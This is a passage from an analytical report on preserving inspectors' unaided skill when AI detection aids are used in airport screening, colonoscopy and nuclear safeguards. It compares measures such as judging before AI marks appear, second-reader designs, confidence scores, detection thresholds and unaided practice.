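*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) tightened the EU's requalification rules from January 2026. Requalification now includes a knowledge test, either an evaluation of performance at work or a practical test, and, for X-ray operators, a standardised image test that covers every relevant category of prohibited item. Anyone who doesn't pass within a reasonable time, normally no more than three months, loses their authorisation. The regulation does not mention AI or specify whether detection software may be running during the image test, so a country could comply by using a test that screeners pass only with the software's help. Requiring the software to be switched off would be a small change, since the test already exists.

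Medicine has a similar gap. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* cites a study in which patients whose doctors found adenomas in fewer than 20% of patients were at least ten times as likely to develop bowel cancer between examinations. Such findings led US professional societies to set minimum standards. But a doctor who finds adenomas in 18% of patients without AI and 26% with it would clear a 20% threshold while using it. Hospitals could correct this by reporting detection rates with and without AI separately.

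### Scores that can cost someone a job

Buser and colleagues note that some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their TIP scores. Their results give strong reason for caution, because in the last half-year of their data, 82% of screeners had seen too few fictional threats for a reliability of 0.8, and none had seen enough for 0.9. Penalties also encourage screeners to flag everything, or to describe the test images to colleagues, which would spoil the measurement for the whole organisation. It seems better to use a low score to trigger retraining and a longer test, and to let only the longer test affect a screener's authorisation.

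When a screener flags a bag and TIP's feedback message indicates that it contained no fictional threat, the bag is suspect and needs a search. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only through TIP may wrongly take the message to mean that the bag is safe. They recommend frequent covert tests alongside TIP so that screeners continue to expect real weapons.

### Testing when the site belongs to someone else

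A nuclear inspectorate would need the host country's consent to plant a broken seal in a store there as a test, and the host would then know which irregularity was planted. If the inspector reported the seal before anyone explained the test, the exercise could lead to an accusation against the host.

The inspectorate has more freedom with material in its own offices. Euratom could insert staged events, filmed at a dummy facility, into copies of surveillance footage and tell the reviewer about each one immediately after the reviewer's decision, as TIP does. This still carries a political risk, because a state accused of cheating could point out that the inspectorate makes fake evidence. The inspectorate would have to keep the original recordings untouched and give someone outside the review team a list of the staged events beforehand. It would be safer to use footage made entirely for testing,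 and present it like any other review job, than to alter real footage.

Testing skills that inspectors use on site, such as recognising a seal that someone has opened and reclosed, requires a dummy store, where inspectors would know that they were being tested. If each inspector examines only ten reclosed seals a year, an individual chart with a limit of 30 would take about 12 years to show a fall from 80% to 70% in the share recognised. With 80 inspectors visiting throughout the year, a shared chart would show a fall across the group in about two months.

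## Which ways of giving assistance keep the inspector's judgement in use?

By the time a chart raises an alarm, inspectors have already been missing targets they used to find. An inspectorate can try to prevent this by arranging the work so that inspectors still have to search and decide for themselves. Researchers have tested several such arrangements, but mostly by observing people while the AI was on. Those tests can show that an arrangement reduces over-reliance, but not that it preserves unaided skill. For example, an inspector who questions every AI mark will accept fewer false ones, but may get no practice at searching the rest of the image.

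### Judging before the marks appear

If the software hides the AI's marks until the inspector has recorded a judgement, the inspector has to search the whole image, and then sees at once where the marks differ from that judgement.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this order and two other forms of "cognitive forcing", their term for making people think before they accept advice. Participants chose which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. One design showed the AI's suggestion only after they had made a first choice, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked. The researchers recruited about 200 people on Mechanical Turk, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*.

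People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the AI showed its suggestion with an explanation. However, *To Trust or to Think* also reports that people tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it. The designs most helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. If a few inspectors accept nearly everything the AI marks, they may be the ones these designs help least.

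Committing to an answer first can also make people defend it, as the radiologists in the knee study did when they kept most of the wrong readings that the AI could have corrected.

The larger drawback of always searching before seeing the marks is lost time. If marks cut a 10-second search to 5 seconds, as a cue did for the group Warden and colleagues tested, the inspector would lose that whole saving. An inspectorate could compromise by hiding the marks at first on a random fifth of items, which would make the average search 6 seconds. Inspectors would still practise whole searches on that fifth, but on the other items they would be as likely to over-rely on the AI as before. Nobody has tested whether a fifth is enough to preserve skill.

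### The AI as a second reader

The AI can work as a second reader, roughly as in the ScreenTrustCAD breast screening study. The inspector who searches never sees the AI's marks, and someone re-examines the items that only the AI flagged.

The benefit depends on whether the person taking the second look accepts the AI's correct findings. In the earlier example of an inspector who finds 80% of targets and an AI that finds 90%, with unrelated errors, of every hundred targets the AI finds 18 that the inspector misses. If that person dismisses half of those 18, the final hit rate is 89% instead of 98%. Such dismissals are more likely if the same inspector has to reconsider an item they have just passed. A colleague who doesn't know whether the finding came from a person or the AI would be a better judge.

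This arrangement should preserve the skill of searching, unless inspectors search less carefully because they know that the AI will check the image. It also takes the most work, because inspectors do the second looks in addition to all their original work. If they inspect 100,000 images a year and the AI wrongly flags 2% of sound items, the false alarms will add about 2,000 second looks a year.

People also differ in how they use a tool that shows its marks throughout, and some treat it as a second reader. For *When AI Meets Expertise*, Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 Canadian endoscopists, the doctors who perform colonoscopies, after a trial of polyp-detection AI. Early-career doctors often responded to every alert, even for tiny growths that might not matter. Mid-career doctors usually searched for themselves and used the AI as a safety net. Most late-career doctors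 stopped using it, although several tried it again every few months to see whether it had improved. None of the 13 relied on the AI alone.

Barkun and colleagues propose that doctors' expertise shapes how much they trust the AI, and that trust determines how much of the searching they delegate to it. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the interviews are weak evidence about behaviour. The researchers selected the 13 doctors deliberately and recorded what they said about their work, not where they looked or what they missed. A doctor could honestly describe the AI as a safety net and still search less than before. An inspectorate that wants the AI to be a second reader should therefore have the software hide the marks instead of relying on inspectors to ignore them.

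### Sorting without losing sight of the rest

Sorting saves the most time and preserves the least judgement about the items it removes, but it may help inspectors judge the rest. Suppose software clears 90% of 100,000 images and misses 5 of the 100 targets. Inspectors then examine 10,000 images with 95 targets, so nearly one image in a hundred contains a target, instead of one in a thousand. People tend to find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, and inspectors get more practice at recognising them per hour. But inspectors cannot find the five targets the software missed, and they see far fewer ordinary images.

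An inspectorate can mix a random sample of the cleared items with the selected ones, without telling the reviewer which are which. In the Euratom example, the software reduced 700 events to 11. Adding 69 of the other 689 would give the reviewer 80 events to examine, still 89% fewer than the original 700. The reviewer would see ordinary footage again, and would have a reason to examine each event properly because the software might not have selected it.

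However, if one of the 689 events were a diversion, it would have only a 10% chance of being in the sample. Even if the reviewer found nothing relevant in the 69 sampled events, up to about 28 of the 689 could still be relevant, at 95% confidence. The inspectorate could narrow that range by combining samples from many review periods. The Swedish mammography trial avoided this sampling problem because a radiologist still read every image.

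### Reasons, explanations and confidence scores

Asking inspectors to justify their decisions makes them examine the evidence before they act on the AI's advice, but the effect depends on which decisions they must justify. If they have to justify only overriding the AI, accepting its output becomes easier, which encourages over-reliance. If they have to justify only accepting its marks, they may start rejecting correct ones. Neither rule makes them search an image that has no marks.

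The time required also depends on how many images need a written reason. At 20 seconds each, writing reasons for the 1,000 marked images takes less than six hours a year, while writing them for all 100,000 images takes more than 550 hours. It seems sensible to require reasons for every decision to accept or reject a mark, and for a random sample of unmarked images.

Some evidence suggests that structured reflection helps. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which explanations with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. Participants in that experiment judged a prediction, which is more like deciding whether a marked shape is a crack than finding an unmarked crack.

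Explanations alone have a weaker record. Earlier studies, which partly motivated the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, suggested that explanations don't reduce over-reliance and may even increase it. *From Text to Trust* (2025) also gave some people analyses written by a large language model, either all at once or one after another, and neither version significantly changed their accuracy or their reliance on the AI. A fluent explanation may reassure people without giving them anything they can check.

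Confidence scores seem more useful. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that when people could see how confident the AI was, they got better at following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Written explanations left their reliance roughly the same. A score can direct an inspector's effort to doubtful marks while adding almost no time. But if a tool scores only its marks, inspectors learn nothing about the targets it missed. The tool could also display the highest score in each unmarked image, so that inspectors search more carefully when that score is just below the threshold for marking. This would not help with targets that the AI scores far below the threshold.

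### Should the AI mark too much?

A detection tool gives each suspicious area a score and marks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the AI miss fewer targets and flag more harmless items. Gastelum and colleagues recommend a lower threshold for safeguards because people can judge a marked object much more easily than find an unmarked one, and because a missed target can be very serious. They also expect that an inspector who is unsure about a mark will ask a colleague or a technical expert, who can dismiss false alarms and teach the inspector something. They give the same advice for novices, even though false marks mislead novices more than experts.

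The main objection, which Gastelum and colleagues acknowledge, is that people stop paying attention to systems that raise too many false alarms. For example, doctors interviewed by Barkun and colleagues about AI in colonoscopy said that false alarms reduced their trust and took mental effort, and some had switched the AI off as a result. The paper cites studies that counted 26 or 27 false alerts per colonoscopy, most of them brief.

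We can calculate how much of this a lower threshold can withstand. Suppose 100,000 images contain 100 targets, and inspectors accept 98% of correct marks and find 30% of unmarked targets. These are the rates for workers without the qualification who had the 90%-accurate aid in Sandia's letter experiments.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Targets the AI marks | 90 | 97 |
| Harmless images it marks | 999 (1%) | 4,995 (5%) |
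| Share of marks that are correct | 1 in 12 | 1 in 52 |
| Targets found, if inspectors accept 98% of correct marks | 91 | 96 |
| Targets found, if they accept 90% of correct marks | 84 | 88 |

With the lower threshold, inspectors find about five more targets a year, provided their behaviour doesn't change. If the extra false alarms reduce the share of correct marks they accept from 98% to below 93%, the gain disappears. A drop that large is easy to imagine, since airport screeners ignored many correct alarms when most of their explosives detector's alarms were false. If each extra false mark takes 10 seconds to dismiss, dismissing them all takes only about 11 hours a year, so lost attention is a much greater danger than lost time.

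The letter experiments can't settle the question because 60% of their images contained a target. All but the poorest aids therefore drew mostly correct boxes, and participants never used a tool whose marks were nearly all false. An inspectorate should test a lower threshold at realistic prevalence and count how many correct marks its inspectors dismiss. Sandia's advice seems most likely to hold where inspectors can check a mark at a glance.

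A lower threshold also does little for unaided skill, since it gives inspectors more marks to judge but less reason to search anywhere else.

### What the layout of a list can change

Even without AI, the way an inspectorate presents information can change how carefully people check it. In *Cognitive Science Evaluation of Safeguards Inspector List Comparison Activities*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues had 15 Sandia employees act as inspectors. The employees compared an "inspector's list" of 36 seal and container numbers with a "facility list" on a screen, and recorded whether each seal was present and had the right container number. Some seals were missing, some had the wrong container number, and four on each list had two digits swapped, such as 239851 and 238951.

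The facility list was always in random order. The inspector's list was in random order, numerical order or the same order as the facility list, and each version came with and without colours showing which column of the facility list to search. Everyone used all six formats.

People were fastest when the two lists were in the same order, but they missed more of the swapped digits. Someone who expects the next number to match can glance at it and move on, much as an inspector might glance at an image that the AI has left unmarked. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, so it did not reveal this problem. The finding about missed swaps is based on only four swapped numbers per person in each format.

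Colour coding made people faster when the lists were in different orders, and the researchers found no significant effect of colour on how many swapped digits people noticed. Colours narrow the search, but people still have to find the number and compare it. Numerical order could have helped too, but without colours only four of the 15 people used it. Those four were significantly faster than the others, so an inspectorate that uses this format should teach people to use the numerical order.

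*Studying visual search without an eye tracker* (Matzen, Stites and Gastelum, 2021) added a second group of 15 people, who could read each entry only while the mouse pointer was over it. The table shows the share of list entries each group classified correctly.

| Format of the inspector's list | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Same order as facility list, colour | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Same order, no colour | 95.0% | 94.0% |
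| Numerical order, colour | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| Numerical order, no colour | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| Random order, colour | 96.1% | 94.0% |
| Random order, no colour | 94.4% | 90.0% |

Across both groups, colours improved accuracy by a small but significant amount, about 1.6 percentage points on average. Colour is a rare example of help that improved both speed and accuracy without a measured loss of attention to detail. However, none of the participants was a practising inspector, and *Human Performance Testing for Cognitive Science-Informed Information Provision* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2018) says that tests with experts are still needed.

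Another Sandia experiment took people on a guided tour of a former nuclear facility. Those who studied a map beforehand learned the layout better. But according to Sandia National Laboratories' *How to multitask when nuclear nonproliferation is on the line*, those who carried the map during the tour were less aware of surroundings it did not highlight. An inspector looking for an undeclared doorway may therefore do better to study the map and then put it away. The same might be true of a phone displaying the AI's list of expected items.

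### What preserves skill once the AI is off

Only one experiment in this comparison tested a preventive measure by checking how well people performed without AI afterwards. *Designing Against Deskilling* had 704 British adults practise ten fraction problems and then solve six alone. The AI assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the answer. After each problem, some participants received metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. It described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for in the next problems. Others earned points for correct answers: 10 if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

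| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the answer | Final problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for an answer (odds ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised their odds of solving a final problem (1.51, 0.98 to 2.33). The points had no significant effect on either. People who earned points used the assistant less overall, but when they did use it, they asked for the full answer 63% of the time, compared with 51% for those who received only feedback. Feedback seems to have helped mainly by making people less likely to ask for several answers in a row. After asking for one answer, people asked for the next one 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without.

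The improvement in unaided performance is borderline. It was significant in the planned one-sided test (p = 0.03) but would not have been in a two-sided test. More importantly, people who had the AI without feedback or points did not do significantly worse than those who had no AI, so the experiment did not find the harm that the feedback was meant to prevent. The researchers suggest that having to ask for an answer already discouraged people from handing the work to the AI, since fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for one. If that is right, a tool that shows marks only on request might also help preserve inspectors' skill.

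The participants were learning or refreshing school arithmetic in a single session, so the result is more relevant to trainees than to veterans. An inspectorate could adapt the idea by having the software report, after each shift, how often an inspector opened the AI's marks before searching. This would be cheap, but no one has shown that it works for inspectors.

Regular unaided practice has the clearest reason to work, because it exercises the skill the inspectorate wants to keep. Bainbridge proposed it for plant operators in 1983, and Barkun and colleagues suggest that early-career doctors train both with and without AI. But none of these studies randomly assigned experts to practise unaided or not. The colonoscopy evidence is mixed, since the Japanese and Polish doctors both kept doing a good deal of unaided work, but only the Polish doctors' detection rate fell. Practice also has to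 include unfamiliar problems. The airline pilots' refresher training may have been weak because it kept to familiar ones.

Ordinary work provides too little of this practice when targets are rare. If 80 inspectors share 100,000 images a year and do 2% of them unaided, each examines 25 images a year without AI. With one target per thousand images, an inspector would see a target unaided about once in 40 years. Practice sessions therefore need planted targets, including kinds that the AI tends to miss, and immediate feedback on every miss. An hour of practice a month would take less than 1% of an inspector's working time. The practice images should differ from those in the skill tests.

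The table separates methods that affect performance with the AI on from those meant to preserve unaided skill. Some belong in both groups in principle, but the evidence covers only the outcomes researchers measured.

| Measure | What it protects | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **While the AI is on** | | | |
| Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's | Correct first judgements; possibly search skill | Buçinca and colleagues found less over-reliance with designs that included this one; no test of lasting skill | Most of the time saved; people may defend wrong answers |
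| AI as a second reader | Independent search | Used in breast screening; effect on skill untested | All of the original work, plus second looks |
| Mixing cleared items into sorted work | Knowledge of what is normal | No direct test | Some of the time saved; catches few rare misses |
| Giving reasons or reflecting | Judgement of the AI's output | Less over-reliance in one diabetes experiment | About 20 seconds per written reason |
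| Explanations alone | Little, on present evidence | No significant change in *From Text to Trust* | Reading time; possible false reassurance |
| Confidence scores | Judgement of doubtful marks | Better-placed reliance in *Engaging with AI* | Very little; no help with confident misses |
| Lower AI threshold | Targets that the AI would otherwise leave unmarked | Indirect, from Sandia's letter experiments | More false alarms, which people may learn to ignore |
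| Colour-coded lists | Speed and accuracy of list checks | Two groups of 15 Sandia employees | Preparing the list |
| **After the AI is off** | | | |
| Feedback on how people use the AI | Learning; possibly established skill | Borderline gain in *Designing Against Deskilling*, in one session of fractions | Reading a short message after each task |
| Regular unaided practice | Search and judgement without AI | Strong rationale; no randomised test with experts | About an hour a month, plus making test items |
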